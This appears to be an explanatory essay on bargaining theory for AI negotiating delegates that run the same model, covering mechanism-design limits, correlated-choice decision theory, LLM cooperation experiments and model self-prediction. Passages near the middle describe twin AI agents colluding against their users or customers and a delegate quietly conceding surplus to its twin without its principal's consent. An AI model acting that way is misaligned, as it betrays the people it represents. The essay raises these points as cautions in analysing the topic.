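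To see why, suppose reservation prices are spread evenly between $0 and $100, and a procedure brings about every worthwhile deal. A buyer with a reservation price of $60 would trade with 60% of sellers. A buyer with a reservation price of $61 could pose as the $60 buyer, make the same payments, and gain $1 more whenever he trades, which is 60 cents more on average. The procedure therefore has to leave the $61 buyer at least 60 cents better off than the $60 buyer, or he will understate his reservation price.

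Adding up these increments from $0 to $60 gives the $60 buyer an average gain of at least $18. Over all buyers, the required gain averages $16.67. By the same argument, sellers must also gain an average of $16.67, for a total of $33.33. But making every worthwhile deal creates an average surplus of only $16.67, or 1/6 on a scale from 0 to 1. An outsider would have to contribute the other $16.67 to keep both sides honest.

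Without a subsidy, the parties must give up the least valuable deals. Myerson and Satterthwaite show that in this case the best possible procedure makes a deal only when the buyer's reservation price exceeds the seller's by at least $25. The average surplus is then $14.06 (9/64 of $100), which is 84% of what is possible. The linear equilibrium of the sealed-offer game achieves exactly this.

The theorem covers any bargaining rules because of an argument called the revelation principle. Instead of playing an equilibrium of a bargaining game, the two sides could report their reservation prices in confidence to a coordinator, who works out what each would have done and carries out the result. If the buyer could gain by lying to the coordinator, he could also have gained in the original game by acting as if he had a different reservation price, which an equilibrium rules out. Honest reports to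 a coordinator can therefore achieve whatever any equilibrium can, so it is enough to prove the limit for honest reports.

Two delegates running the same model are rather like this coordinator. Even if they could choose a policy together and agreed to exchange their principals' limits and split the surplus, the principals would have reason to misstate those limits to their delegates.

The limit doesn't apply to every negotiation. Everyone knows that the concert ticket is worth more to the buyer than to the seller, so they would always trade at a fixed price of $60. Ausubel and colleagues point out that private information about patience doesn't prevent efficient trade either, because the parties can agree on a price between their known reservation prices.

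Gaps between the possible reservation prices can also matter. In an example from Myerson and Satterthwaite, the seller's reservation price is either $1 or $4 and the buyer's is either $0 or $3, with even odds. A trade is worthwhile only when the seller's price is $1 and the buyer's is $3, and both sides would then accept a fixed price of $2.

Competition also gives traders less reason to hide their reservation prices. Ausubel and colleagues describe a result for markets with m buyers and m sellers, where the price balances reported supply and demand. As m grows, the amount by which each trader misstates their reservation price shrinks at least as fast as 1/m, and the lost surplus at least as fast as 1/m².

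### How learning from refusals can hurt a seller

A seller who learns about the buyer during the negotiation can end up worse off than one who learns nothing. In the ticket example, there is an 80% chance that the buyer will pay up to $100. If only the seller names prices and she can make just one demand, she asks $100 and earns $80 on average.

Now the seller can name a new price after each refusal, but each round of delay takes 5% off both sides' gains. The $100 buyer knows that she will ask $60 once she is confident that he has only $60. Waiting one round for that price would gain him $40, which is worth $38 to him now, so he will pay at most $62 today. In the equilibrium that Ausubel and colleagues derive for two types of buyer, the seller asks $62 and then $60. She earns 0.8 × $62 + 0.2 × 0.95 × $60 = $61, which is $19 less than she would earn if she could not learn from a refusal and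 change her price.

This is the Coase property again. Ronald Coase suggested in 1972 that a monopolist selling a durable good would have this problem. Gul, Sonnenschein and Wilson (1985), in *Foundation of Dynamic Monopoly and the Coase Conjecture*, illustrate it with a seller of mineral water who can pump it from the spring at no cost and change the price at will. If the seller tries to charge each customer the most they would pay by starting high and lowering the price quickly, the customers wait for it to fall. Gul and colleagues show that their analysis also applies to one seller facing one buyer with a private reservation price.

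A seller's opening price provably falls towards the lowest reservation price a buyer might have as the time between offers shrinks. Ausubel and colleagues give figures for a seller with no costs and a buyer whose reservation price is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100, at an interest rate of 10% a year. The seller opens at $4.20 if she can make a new offer every week, and at $1.63 if she can make one every day. By the same formula, an AI negotiator that could make an offer every minute would open at about 4 cents. The seller's average profit is half her opening price. If she could commit to a single price, she would ask $50 and earn $25 on average.

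Responding quickly can destroy a seller's bargaining power, even though it looks like an advantage of AI delegates. To benefit from her knowledge of the buyer's policy, she needs a way to make a final demand that he believes. The shared model could make this harder, because the buyer's delegate could run it in the seller's role and see whether it keeps its price after a refusal. If it usually lowers its price, the buyer's delegate should wait.

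For this result, Gul and colleagues assume that buyers' strategies are stationary, meaning that whether a buyer accepts a price doesn't depend on the seller's earlier prices. This normally follows from equilibrium when every possible buyer clearly values the good at more than it costs the seller, as with the ticket. When reservation prices go all the way down to her cost, it is only an assumption, and there are other equilibria in which she lowers her price slowly because cutting it faster would make buyers expect very low prices from then on. According to Ausubel and colleagues, she can earn nearly as much in some of these equilibria as she could by committing to a price.

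Prices can also fall more slowly when the seller has private information of her own. *Bargaining with Persistent Private Information* (Ortner, 2020) models a seller who privately observes a production cost that changes over time. She lowers her prices gradually in the early stages, and the parties trade later than they should.

### Why a buyer may stop making real offers

A buyer who can make counteroffers may have good reason not to make serious ones. Suppose the two sides take turns, everyone knows that the seller has no costs, and the buyer makes an offer that only buyers with a reservation price of at least $80 would make. If offers can follow each other quickly, the seller can then hold out for at least about half of that, or $40. If the buyer instead makes an offer too low to be serious, the seller learns only that his reservation price may be lower, and her next price is close to zero.

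Under what Ausubel and colleagues call the Silence Theorem, if the parties can make offers frequently enough, the buyer never makes a serious offer, whatever his reservation price. He waits for the seller to name a price he likes. The theorem depends on stationary strategies and a few other restrictions. The offers don't have to be very frequent. With reservation prices spread evenly and an interest rate of 10% a year, any gap of less than 21 months between offers is short enough.

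The same thing happens with only two types of buyer, in an equilibrium that Ausubel and Deneckere single out by restricting what the seller may infer from an unexpected offer. Both types make meaningless counteroffers until the seller is convinced that the buyer has the lower reservation price. Bargaining takes more rounds and the delay is longer than when only the seller makes offers. Allowing counteroffers therefore makes bargaining less efficient, because the buyer gains by making ones that tell the seller nothing useful.

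If the buyer makes all the offers and everyone knows the seller's cost, he offers her exactly that cost, whatever his own reservation price, and she accepts. She therefore can't infer his reservation price from the offer. According to Ausubel and colleagues, this is the only equilibrium.

A buyer might still reveal a low reservation price by waiting, as in Admati and Perry's model. But Ausubel and colleagues note that this works only if the seller can't reach him while he waits. Once he has chosen a long delay, she knows his reservation price is low, and both would prefer to settle immediately at the lower price. If they could, a buyer with a higher reservation price would start the same wait and expect her to call, so waiting would no longer reveal a low one. A delegate that always answers messages may therefore be unable to send this signal.

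### When the same parties meet again

A buyer who expects to deal with the same seller again has even more to lose by revealing his reservation price. Economists call this the ratchet effect. *Planning under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect* (Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole, 1985) studies it in central planning, where a firm that produces a lot this year can expect a more demanding target next year, so firms produce less than they could.

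Suppose a buyer wants a ticket every week for ten weeks and values each at either $100 or $60. In the first week the seller asks $80. If the $100 buyer accepts, he gains $20, but he has shown that he isn't a $60 buyer, and she asks $100 for the other nine tickets. If he refuses, she takes him for a $60 buyer and asks $60 from then on, so he gains $40 on each of the other nine tickets, or $360 in total. He should refuse, even though $80 is less than the ticket is worth to him.

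To get him to reveal his reservation price in the first week, she would have to offer him a gain of at least $360 on the first ticket, which means giving him the ticket and $260 in cash. But a buyer with a reservation price of $60 would also take that offer, then stop buying when the price rose to $100, so she still couldn't tell them apart.

*The Dynamics of Incentive Contracts* (Laffont and Tirole, 1988) finds something similar when one party updates the terms after observing the other's first-period performance. Whatever first-period terms that party offers, no equilibrium fully separates the other's types, and many types behave alike.

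The effect can be very expensive for the seller. *Perfect Bayesian Equilibria in Repeated Sales* (Devanur, Peres and Sivan, 2014) considers a seller who offers the same buyer a fresh fish every day. The buyer's value for a fish never changes, and the seller can't commit to future prices. The paper cites Hart and Tirole and Schmidt, who showed that in every equilibrium, until the last few days, the seller charges the lowest value the buyer might have for a fish.

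If the buyer's value is spread evenly from $0 to $100, a seller who could commit to her prices would ask $50 every day and earn an average of $2,500 over 100 days. Without commitment, her total earnings don't grow with the number of days. The buyer pays almost nothing for most of the relationship because buying at a higher price would lead the seller to charge him more later.

A seller does considerably better if she promises not to raise the price after a purchase. Devanur and colleagues find that her total revenue then grows with the square root of the number of days, reaching roughly $700 over 100 days. The buyer can safely accept a fair price because she can't use his acceptance to charge him more, so she can learn something from his choices about what he is willing to pay. Phone and internet companies make a similar promise when they offer one- or two-year contracts.

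Selling to several buyers at one common price can have a similar effect, because the seller has less scope to use any one buyer's purchases against him. Devanur and colleagues describe later work by Immorlica and others in which a seller who must set a common price can earn a constant fraction of what she would earn with full commitment.

The ratchet is weaker if reservation prices change between deals, because old information becomes less useful. Kennan (2001), in *Repeated Bargaining with Persistent Private Information*, models a buyer and seller who negotiate a series of contracts while the surplus moves between two levels. If the buyer agrees to an aggressive demand, the seller makes another one next time, because the surplus has probably stayed high. Her information about the buyer goes through cycles set off by the success or failure of her demands. A delegate in this position has to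 weigh today's deal against a tougher demand in the next negotiation, but not against a permanently higher price.

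## Whether twins should choose to reveal, conceal or exploit together

So far, each delegate has chosen its policy as if its choice were independent of the other side's. That assumption is reasonable for unrelated models, but two copies of one model may well reason alike. If a delegate decides to exploit its twin using its knowledge of their shared policy, the twin has probably decided to do the same.

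### The argument from correlated choice

Suppose the buyer's delegate has a $90 limit for the bicycle, the seller's has a $20 limit, and each has worked out the other's limit. Before seeing what its twin does, each must either propose an even split of the $70 surplus or hold out for most of it. If both propose the split, each side gains $35. If only one holds out, its side gains $60 and the other gains $10. If both hold out, they settle after a long delay, and each side's gain is worth $15.

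The argument for proposing the split goes as follows:

1. The delegates run the same model and face the same kind of decision, so they will probably decide alike.

2. If the buyer's delegate holds out, this is evidence that the seller's delegate is holding out too.

3. A delegate should judge each option by what is likely to happen if it takes that option, including what the choice indicates about its twin.

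4. It should therefore compare the $35 from both splitting with the $15 from both holding out. The $60 matters little, because the twin is unlikely to split while it holds out.

5. Since $35 is more than $15, it should propose the split.

Splitting can be the better choice even if the twins aren't certain to choose alike. If m is the chance that the other twin makes the same choice, a twin gains 35m + 10(1 − m) on average by splitting and 15m + 60(1 − m) by holding out. Splitting is better when m is above 5/7, or about 71%.

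The same reasoning applies when a delegate decides whether to disguise its limit. If its twin will probably make the same choice, the delegate should compare the outcome if both make honest offers with the outcome if both make misleading ones.

### The causal reply

Step 3 comes from evidential decision theory. It fails under causal decision theory, where a delegate should consider only what its choice causes. The buyer's delegate can't change the seller's delegate's decision through its own. Holding out gains $60 instead of $35 if the twin splits, and $15 instead of $10 if the twin also holds out. A friend of the buyer who had seen the seller's decision would therefore advise holding out, whatever that decision was.

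An evidential theorist can answer that some of these comparisons involve outcomes that can't happen. Two exact copies with the same input and no randomness must produce the same output, so neither can hold out alone. Pairs of delegates that follow the friend's advice get $15 each, while pairs that ignore it get $35 each. A causal theorist would reply that the delegates that followed the advice did badly because each faced an opponent that held out, and that either would have got only $10 by splitting.

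According to *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023), several theories recommend cooperating with an exact copy, including evidential decision theory, functional decision theory and some variants of causal decision theory. Functional decision theory treats the two choices as logically tied, because both are outputs of the same calculation.

In practice, step 1 may matter more than this dispute. Delegates' replies are partly random, and their roles, limits and perhaps instructions differ, so even an evidential theorist might put m below 71%. The argument also matters only for choices a delegate makes before it sees what its twin does. Once it can respond to the twin's offers, it has an ordinary causal reason for restraint, because the twin can retaliate.

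### Letting policies compare themselves

The bicycle decision is a version of the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) found a way to get cooperation without settling the philosophical question. In their model, two principals each submit a policy, and before acting, each policy receives a number that measures how different the two policies are.

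In one example, two players each get 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0. Each player's principal chooses a threshold, and the player's policy cooperates if the measured difference is no higher than that threshold. The measured difference is the gap between the two thresholds plus a random error between 0 and 1.

If both principals choose a threshold of 1, both policies always cooperate. Suppose one principal lowers its threshold to 0.9 so that its policy sometimes defects. The gap is now 0.1, so its policy defects 20% of the time and the other policy defects 10% of the time. The principal gains 0.2 on average from its own policy's defections but loses 0.3 from the other policy's, so it does better to keep its threshold at 1.

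A causal theorist can accept this, because changing the policy causes the number to change. But the number has to measure how the policies handle the decision at hand. Knowing that two delegates run the same model isn't enough, since one principal could have told its delegate to hold out.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, with a suitable measure of difference, an equilibrium can produce any outcome that gives each player at least as much as it could guarantee itself against a hostile opponent. Many of these outcomes are lopsided. Their proof that the best equilibrium treats both players equally requires further conditions, including that the game is symmetric and that each player's action adds a separate amount to each payoff. A price negotiation meets neither of these two conditions, because the buyer and seller have different roles and an offer is worth nothing unless the other side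 accepts it.

The researchers also trained neural networks on a more complex prisoner's dilemma. They first trained each network to do well against copies of itself and against random opponents, and then trained pairs against each other. In 26 of 28 runs, the pairs settled on partial cooperation. The average payoff was −2.77, compared with −1 for full cooperation and −5 for mutual defection. Without the first stage, the networks generally ended up defecting.

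### An equilibrium for agents that change course together

*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) builds the correlation into the definition of equilibrium. The definition applies to symmetric games, in which the players have the same options and could swap places without changing the payoffs. Let b be the chance that if one player switches to a new strategy, the other switches to it too. A shared strategy is a similarity equilibrium if, given b, no player would gain by switching.

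When b is 0, this is the ordinary definition of equilibrium. When b is 1, the players are exact copies, and the qualifying strategies are those that give each player the most when everyone follows them.

In their prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation gives each player 2, mutual defection gives each 1, and a lone defector gets 3 while a lone cooperator gets 0. A player who considers switching expects the other to switch too with probability b. A cooperator therefore expects an average of 3 − 2b from defecting, and a defector expects 2b from cooperating. If b is above one-half, the cooperator would get less than its current 2 by switching and the defector would get more than its current 1, so full cooperation is the only similarity equilibrium.

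In a two-player game, any similarity equilibrium pays each player within R × (1 − b) of what the best shared strategy would pay, where R is the difference between the highest and lowest payoffs. The possible loss is therefore small when b is slightly less than 1. With payoffs from 0 to 3 and b at 0.95, it is at most 0.15. But when b is strictly between 0 and 1, some games have no similarity equilibrium.

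The definition assumes that evidence about the other player counts, as in step 3 of the argument. Kundu and colleagues acknowledge that a causal theorist who saw b as a mere correlation would still defect, but they are mainly interested in whether the definition describes what language models do.

### How language models respond to a similarity score

The researchers told nine language models to maximise their own points in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. The prompt stated, on a scale from 0% to 100%, how similarly the other agent reasoned about the problem. They collected ten answers from each model at each level of similarity.

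When the prompt didn't mention similarity, every model except GPT-4o, the oldest, defected essentially every time. When the prompt included a similarity score, six of the nine models always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%. They reached full cooperation at scores between 60% and 80%, somewhat above the theoretical threshold of 50%.

Of the other three models, GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level and tended to reason that the other agent was a separate decision-maker. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at a score of 80%, but its cooperation fell to zero as the score rose further. GPT-4o both cooperated and defected at every level.

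The models' written reasoning suggests that most cooperated out of self-interest. Maximising their own payoff was important throughout, and the argument that a similar agent would make the same choice became more common as the score rose. In a variant with larger benefits from cooperation, three of the five models tested began cooperating at much lower scores, as the theory predicts.

This looks like correlated-choice reasoning, but the models were not careful about the evidence for it. In another test, the models were told that the similarity score came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 still cooperated when the score was high. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 generally recognised that such a score was meaningless, but sometimes cooperated when it reached 100%.

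Pairs of models also played with real scores, calculated by comparing their answers to existing tests. Whether the same models cooperated or defected depended on which test the scores came from. With scores from moral questions or personality tests, they got about 72% of the possible benefit from cooperation. With scores from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge on which their answers differed a lot, they got almost none.

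A delegate that knows it faces a twin has better evidence than a score from coin tosses, but it would still have to judge whether the shared model makes its twin likely to make the same choice in this negotiation. Kundu and colleagues cite other 2026 work in which cooperation depended on whether models expected the other agent to reason as they did, not on whether the two were the same model.

### Why a negotiation is symmetric only at the start

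None of those experiments involved a buyer and a seller with private reservation prices. "Do what I do" has a clear meaning in the prisoner's dilemma, but not when one delegate wants a low price, the other wants a high one, and each knows a limit that the other doesn't.

The negotiation becomes symmetric if we treat the two copies as choosing a single policy before either learns its role or its limit. The policy says what to do in every case, such as being a buyer with a limit of $90 or a seller with a limit of $20. The result for exact copies then applies, so they should choose the policy with the highest average gain.

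That doesn't settle the price, however. Each copy is as likely to buy as to sell, so an extra dollar for the seller is worth as much to it as an extra dollar for the buyer. If the seller always infers the buyer's limit and charges all of it, each copy does as well on average as it would with an even split, as long as both policies make every worthwhile deal. The twins therefore have a reason to avoid losing deals, but no reason to prefer an even split to one-sided exploitation.

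Real principals know whether they are buying or selling, so a more useful comparison begins after roles are assigned but before reservation prices are known. The following figures are calculated from the sealed-offer model, not taken from any of these papers. They assume that reservation prices are spread evenly from 0 to 1, that principals tell their delegates their true prices, and that each delegate can read the other's price.

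If the delegates split every surplus evenly, a buyer with reservation price v gains (v − c)/2 from each seller whose reservation price c is below v. Averaged over all sellers, his expected gain is v²/4. He would get the same if both sides offered their reservation prices in the sealed-offer game and traded at the midpoint.

In the linear equilibrium of that game, he trades only with sellers whose reservation prices are at least 1/4 below his. The price is (v + c)/3 + 1/6, so he gains 2(v − 1/4)/3 − c/3 from each trade. Adding up these gains for all values of c from 0 to v − 1/4 gives an expected gain of (v − 1/4)²/2. Buyers below 1/4 gain nothing. In dollars, with reservation prices from $0 to $100, the comparison is:

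| Buyer's reservation price | Expected gain if both limits are read and the surplus is split | Expected gain in the linear equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| $30 | $2.25 | $0.13 |
| $60 | $9.00 | $6.13 |
| $90 | $20.25 | $21.13 |
| $100 | $25.00 | $28.13 |
| Average over all buyers | $8.33 | $7.03 |

On the scale from 0 to 1, each side gains an average of 1/12 when both delegates read each other's limits and 9/128 in the linear equilibrium, half of the joint gains of 1/6 and 9/64. A buyer who doesn't yet know his reservation price should therefore prefer that both delegates read each other's limits. Once he knows it, he should prefer the linear equilibrium if his reservation price is above about $85. Such a buyer already trades with most sellers in that equilibrium, so he would gain little from the extra deals and lose more by paying higher prices. For the same reason, sellers with reservation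 prices below about $15 should prefer the linear equilibrium, since they already trade with most buyers and would otherwise receive lower prices.

A buyer with a $90 limit can't necessarily keep his $21.13 by refusing to let that limit be read. If only buyers with limits above $85 refused, the seller's delegate would infer from a refusal that it faced one of them, and it would raise its asking price.

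### What a delegate owes a principal who would pay $90

A delegate that already has a $90 limit can judge policies either with that limit in mind or as it would have before knowing it. If it follows the policy that looked best before it knew the limit, its principal ends up an average of 88 cents worse off than in the linear equilibrium.

Under updateless decision theory, an agent should follow the policy it would have chosen in advance, even when it has since learned that another policy would serve it better. In *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, DiGiovanni (2026) treats resolving to decide this way as a form of commitment. His model leaves out private information and the strategic choices of AI developers, but it includes commitments that the agents themselves could make before talks begin. One of his examples is putting strong norms of impartiality or symmetry in an auditable model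 spec, the document that sets out how a model should behave.

The case for such a commitment depends on the principal. A firm that makes hundreds of purchases, with reservation prices spread across the whole range, would gain about $1.30 per negotiation on average, so it should accept smaller gains on its most valuable purchases. Someone buying one bicycle who knows he would pay up to $90 has no other purchases to make up for the loss.

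If the delegate adopts the earlier viewpoint without telling its principal, it spends his money to honour an agreement he never made. Kundu and colleagues warn that similar agents might collude against their users or third parties. In one of their games, two competing sellers set prices, and when b is above two-thirds, the only similarity equilibrium is for both to charge the highest price, which benefits the sellers and harms their customers. A delegate that goes easy on its twin may similarly harm its own principal, unless the principal knew it would do this and chose it anyway.

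Principals who do know may respond by misstating their limits. Suppose the delegates read each other's instructed limits perfectly and settle halfway between them, and sellers are honest with their delegates. By the same kind of calculation, a buyer who would pay up to $90 does best by telling his delegate that his limit is $60. He misses some deals but pays less in the others, and his expected gain rises from $20.25 to $27.

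If sellers do the same, the principals are in effect playing the sealed-offer game, with the limits they give their delegates as the offers. In the linear equilibrium, the $90 buyer gives his delegate a limit of $68.33. The average gain returns to $7.03, even though the delegates read each other perfectly and are fair. Correlation between the delegates can't prevent this, because people choose the limits.

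### Correlated choice when types are private

Treutlein developed a general model of correlated choice with private types. He asks whether agents in distant parts of the universe, who can never communicate, might still cooperate because they reason alike. He treats this as a bargaining problem in which no agent knows exactly what the others want.

The model uses dependency equilibrium, an idea that the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn introduced. In a dependency equilibrium, a player's beliefs about the others can change with its own action, and it takes the action with the highest expected payoff given those beliefs. In a Bayesian equilibrium, by contrast, a player assumes that the others will behave the same way whatever it does.

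One of Treutlein's examples shows why private types matter. Each player has one of two types, with equal probability, and chooses either to cooperate or to benefit only its own type. Cooperating gives every player 2 points. Benefiting only its own type gives 3 points to each player of that type, including itself, and nothing to the others.

With two players, cooperation fails even if they are certain to make the same choice. Each player gets 4 points on average by cooperating and 4.5 by acting selfishly. This is because the two may have the same type, in which case both score higher if they act selfishly. With ten other players, each gets 22 points by cooperating and 18 by acting selfishly, so everyone cooperating can be a dependency equilibrium.

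A buyer's delegate never bargains with another buyer, so it doesn't face this problem in the same form. If the other player in the example were certain to have the opposite type, perfect correlation would make cooperation worth 4 points and selfishness 3. But a buyer's delegate still has to consider what it would do with other limits, since its twin doesn't know its actual limit.

Treutlein proves that a set of fixed choices is a dependency equilibrium if it leaves every type at least as well off as some Bayesian equilibrium does. He calculates payoffs after each player has learned its type, as the $90 buyer in the table has. Honest offers leave that buyer worse off than the linear equilibrium does, so comparing them with that equilibrium doesn't show that they are a dependency equilibrium.

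Honest offers do pass when compared with a different equilibrium of the sealed-offer game, in which every buyer bids $0, every seller asks $100 and nobody trades. No type does worse with honest offers than with no trade. So if offers are restricted to a finite list of prices, the theorem implies that honesty is a dependency equilibrium, even for the $90 buyer. This requires him to believe that if his delegate bids below his limit, the seller's delegate will have asked $100.

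That is a strange belief about a twin. It would be more natural to expect that if one delegate misstates its limit, the other does so by a similar amount, as in the linear equilibrium. With that belief, the $90 buyer prefers to misstate. The theorem doesn't specify which beliefs twins would have, and Treutlein notes that it is too restrictive to assume they share them unless something like repeated dealings or mutual simulation makes them do so. He shows that if players' choices are in fact independent, only the Bayesian equilibria remain.

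Because so many outcomes qualify, the players also need a way to pick one. Treutlein suggests that they might settle on the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of their gains over no agreement. For a known surplus of $70, this gives each side $35.

### Revealing a limit only to a counterpart that does the same

A delegate that could prove its principal's exact reservation price could avoid guessing about correlation, but the proof doesn't help a buyer if the seller can then make a final demand. Suppose the seller has no costs and thinks the buyer's reservation price is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100. Without proof, she asks $50. If a buyer proves that his reservation price is $40, she demands $40 and he gains nothing.

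A less precise proof can help both sides. Suppose buyers can prove only that their reservation price is at most $50. The seller asks buyers with this proof for $25 and still asks the rest for $50. Buyers between $25 and $50 can now trade, and the seller's average gain rises from $25 to $31.25. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) analyses situations like this, in which the informed party would do badly if the other side knew everything. With evidence to disclose, that party can get virtually any payoff it could get by committing to a disclosure plan in advance. In some equilibria, though, it does worse than if it had no evidence to disclose.

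*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) describes players who can make their disclosure depend on the other side's. Before the talks, each player chooses a device, such as a computer program, that controls what the player reveals and does. The device reveals its player's private information and carries out an agreed plan if the other side's device matches it. Otherwise, it reveals nothing and punishes the other side.

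In a negotiation, the punishment can be a refusal to trade. The buyer with a $90 reservation price would then get $20.25 on average by adopting the matching device and nothing by choosing another. He might wish that nobody had such devices, but if the seller uses one, he should adopt the matching one.

DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that payoffs can arise in equilibrium in their model if and only if some plan can produce them and each type gets at least as much as it could while the others punished it. This allows every worthwhile deal to take place, which Myerson and Satterthwaite showed to be impossible under ordinary bargaining. A buyer can't gain by posing as someone with a lower reservation price, because disclosures are verifiable and the seller won't deal with him unless he discloses.

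The simplest version works only if both sides use the exact programs in the agreed plan. Two different programs might punish each other even if both would disclose and split the surplus. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore also describe a program that predicts what the other program would do and cooperates if the other would. To avoid an endless chain of predictions, the program discloses and cooperates without checking with a small probability ε.

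This leaves it slightly open to exploitation. A player can expect to gain at most u × (1/(1 − ε)² − 1) by cheating, where u is the highest payoff in the game. If u is $100 and ε is 1%, that is about $2.03.

The arrangement requires more than a shared model. Each side has to verify which program controls the other's behaviour, and DiGiovanni and Clifton say that AI systems and human institutions of the time lacked the necessary transparency and ability to make commitments. Inspecting a program could also reveal its private information before the other side had disclosed anything. They suggest keeping the bargaining code separate from that information, or having copies of the agents inspect each other inside a secure box that deletes its contents if a copy tries to send out anything it shouldn't.

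Even then, inspection would reveal only the limits in the delegates' instructions, so they would need other evidence of the true reservation prices, such as a written offer the buyer has received from another seller.

A shared model could still make such devices easier to build. DiGiovanni and Clifton worry that agents from different developers might be unable to understand each other's commitments unless the developers coordinate. Two delegates running the same model at least start from the same design.

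## What a delegate knows about its twin's policy and instructions

Two delegates can have the same weights, the numbers that training produces, and still follow different offer policies. The weights determine how likely each next word is after a given text. In a negotiation, that text includes the principal's instructions, the messages so far and anything the delegate has looked up. A buyer's delegate that has just found a similar bicycle for $60 will probably offer less than one that hasn't looked. The software that runs the model also has a temperature setting, which controls how random the choice of words is.

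In the earlier notation, an offer is f(r, x), and the weights determine f. The instructions, tools, settings and history are part of x, and a twin shares them only if its principal and software happen to supply the same ones.

These differences can matter a good deal. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) cites experiments by Imas and colleagues in which outcomes still varied substantially between principals even when agents did the bargaining for them. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) describes a negotiation competition in which agents with a warm persona reached agreement more often than others but gained less than agents with dominant strategies. In Project Deal, however, instructions to bargain hard had little effect on prices. Technical settings can change behaviour too. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, report that Claude Sonnet 5 refused one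 question outright with reasoning off but answered it with reasoning on.

### Asking the model and running it

A seller's delegate could try to learn its twin's policy by self-prediction. For example, it could ask itself what it would offer for a bicycle if it were the buyer and had a limit of $90, then use the answer to forecast the twin's offer. This takes only one question, but the answer is only the model's own description of what it would do.

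The alternative is likelihood comparison, which extends the earlier tally of opening offers to any point in the talks. For each candidate limit, the delegate reconstructs the situation as its twin would see it, including the messages so far, and counts how often the model makes the twin's actual offer. It then applies Bayes' rule to these counts to estimate how probable each limit is.

Suppose the twin's reservation price could be $60, $75 or $90, each equally likely before any offers, and the twin opens at $50. The probabilities in this table are invented.

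| Buyer's limit | Chance of opening at $50 | Posterior after a $50 opening |
|---|---|---|
| $60 | 8% | 10% |
| $75 | 32% | 40% |
| $90 | 40% | 50% |

Each posterior is the chance in the middle column divided by the column's total of 80%. If the seller's limit is $20 and she can make one final demand, her best demand before the opening was $60, which guaranteed a gain of $40. After the opening, a demand of $75 succeeds nine times in ten and earns $49.50 on average.

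If she instead asks $80 and the talks go on, the delegate can update its estimate of the buyer's limit using the longer history. Say the buyer's delegate raises its offer to $58, which it would do 5% of the time with a $60 limit, 20% with a $75 limit and 40% with a $90 limit. Multiplying these by the previous posteriors and rescaling gives about 2%, 28% and 70%. The best final demand is still $75, which would earn about $54 on average, compared with about $49 for a demand of $90.

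With 100 runs for each limit, a true probability of 8% could easily come out as 5% or 11%. If the delegate can see the probabilities the model assigns to words, it can avoid this error by calculating the probability of the twin's message under each limit. This calculation also uses the evidence in the wording. If each of the 40 words in a message is 5% more likely with a $90 limit than with a $60 one, the whole message is about seven times as likely.

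But the same multiplication magnifies mistakes. If the twin's principal asked for a cheerful tone and the delegate's reconstruction leaves that out, the delegate may mistake the cheerful wording for a sign of a high limit. If the twin reasons privately before it writes, the delegate has to average over many lines of reasoning that could have led to the message, rather than rely on a single score.

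A delegate could use likelihood comparison on any counterpart whose model it can identify and use, not only on a twin. If it can run copies of its own model, it can probably run other companies' models too. Sharing a model would give a special advantage if models could predict their own behaviour better than outsiders can.

### How well models predict themselves

Early evidence was encouraging. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained a model on about 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, then asked it to predict its behaviour on new prompts, such as the second character of its answer or whether it would choose the option that brought more wealth. They trained a second model on the same examples of the first model's behaviour. If only the training data mattered, both models should have predicted the first model's behaviour equally well.

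Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, generally the stronger model, predicted Llama's behaviour correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o predicted its own behaviour with 49.4% accuracy, and Llama predicted GPT-4o's with 36.6%. The researchers then trained GPT-4o on answers from a Claude model to change its behaviour. GPT-4o's predictions about itself matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7%, although nobody had trained it to describe the new behaviour.

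The predictions also captured some of the randomness in the answers, which is necessary for applying Bayes' rule. On one task, the average error in Llama's predicted probabilities fell from 23.0 to 8.7 after it was trained on its own behaviour. Training a different model on Llama's behaviour reduced the error only to 21.3.

An ordinary delegate wouldn't have had this training, and without it the models did about as well as always guessing the most common answer. Even the trained models failed to predict properties of longer outputs, such as the sentiment of a film review they would write. Binder and colleagues suggest that a trained model may briefly simulate its answer internally, which would work for a word but not for a page. A counteroffer may be a single number, but it can depend on pages of messages and private reasoning.

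In a test closer to bargaining, they trained models to predict whether Llama would abandon an answer when asked "Are you sure?" Llama predicted its own behavior correctly 74.5% of the time, slightly less often than GPT-4o, which predicted Llama's behavior correctly 76.5% of the time. Training on self-prediction also did not clearly help models coordinate with copies of themselves.

Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, argue that a model introspects only if its method is more reliable than any method an outsider could use with the same or less computation. This is a sensible standard for a twin too, since a delegate gains nothing special from knowledge that any counterpart could get with as little computation.

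In one study, four models wrote a sentence and then judged whether their own temperature setting was high or low. They nearly always answered "high" after a request for a crazy sentence and "low" after a request for a factual one, whatever the real setting. In a second test, models judged their own temperature no better than other models judged it, and no better than chance. A delegate therefore can't count on knowing even its own temperature setting, which is part of its policy.

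Blandfort and Pawar ran the broadest recent test, with nine sets of behavioural evaluations and twelve model configurations, including Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. For example, they measured how often each model gave up a correct answer under pressure in different school and university subjects. They then asked each model to predict its rates and calculated the correlation between the predicted and measured rates, which is 1 for a perfect linear match and 0 for none.

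| What the prediction used | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model's forecast about itself from a general description | 0.04 |
| The model's forecast about itself after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 |
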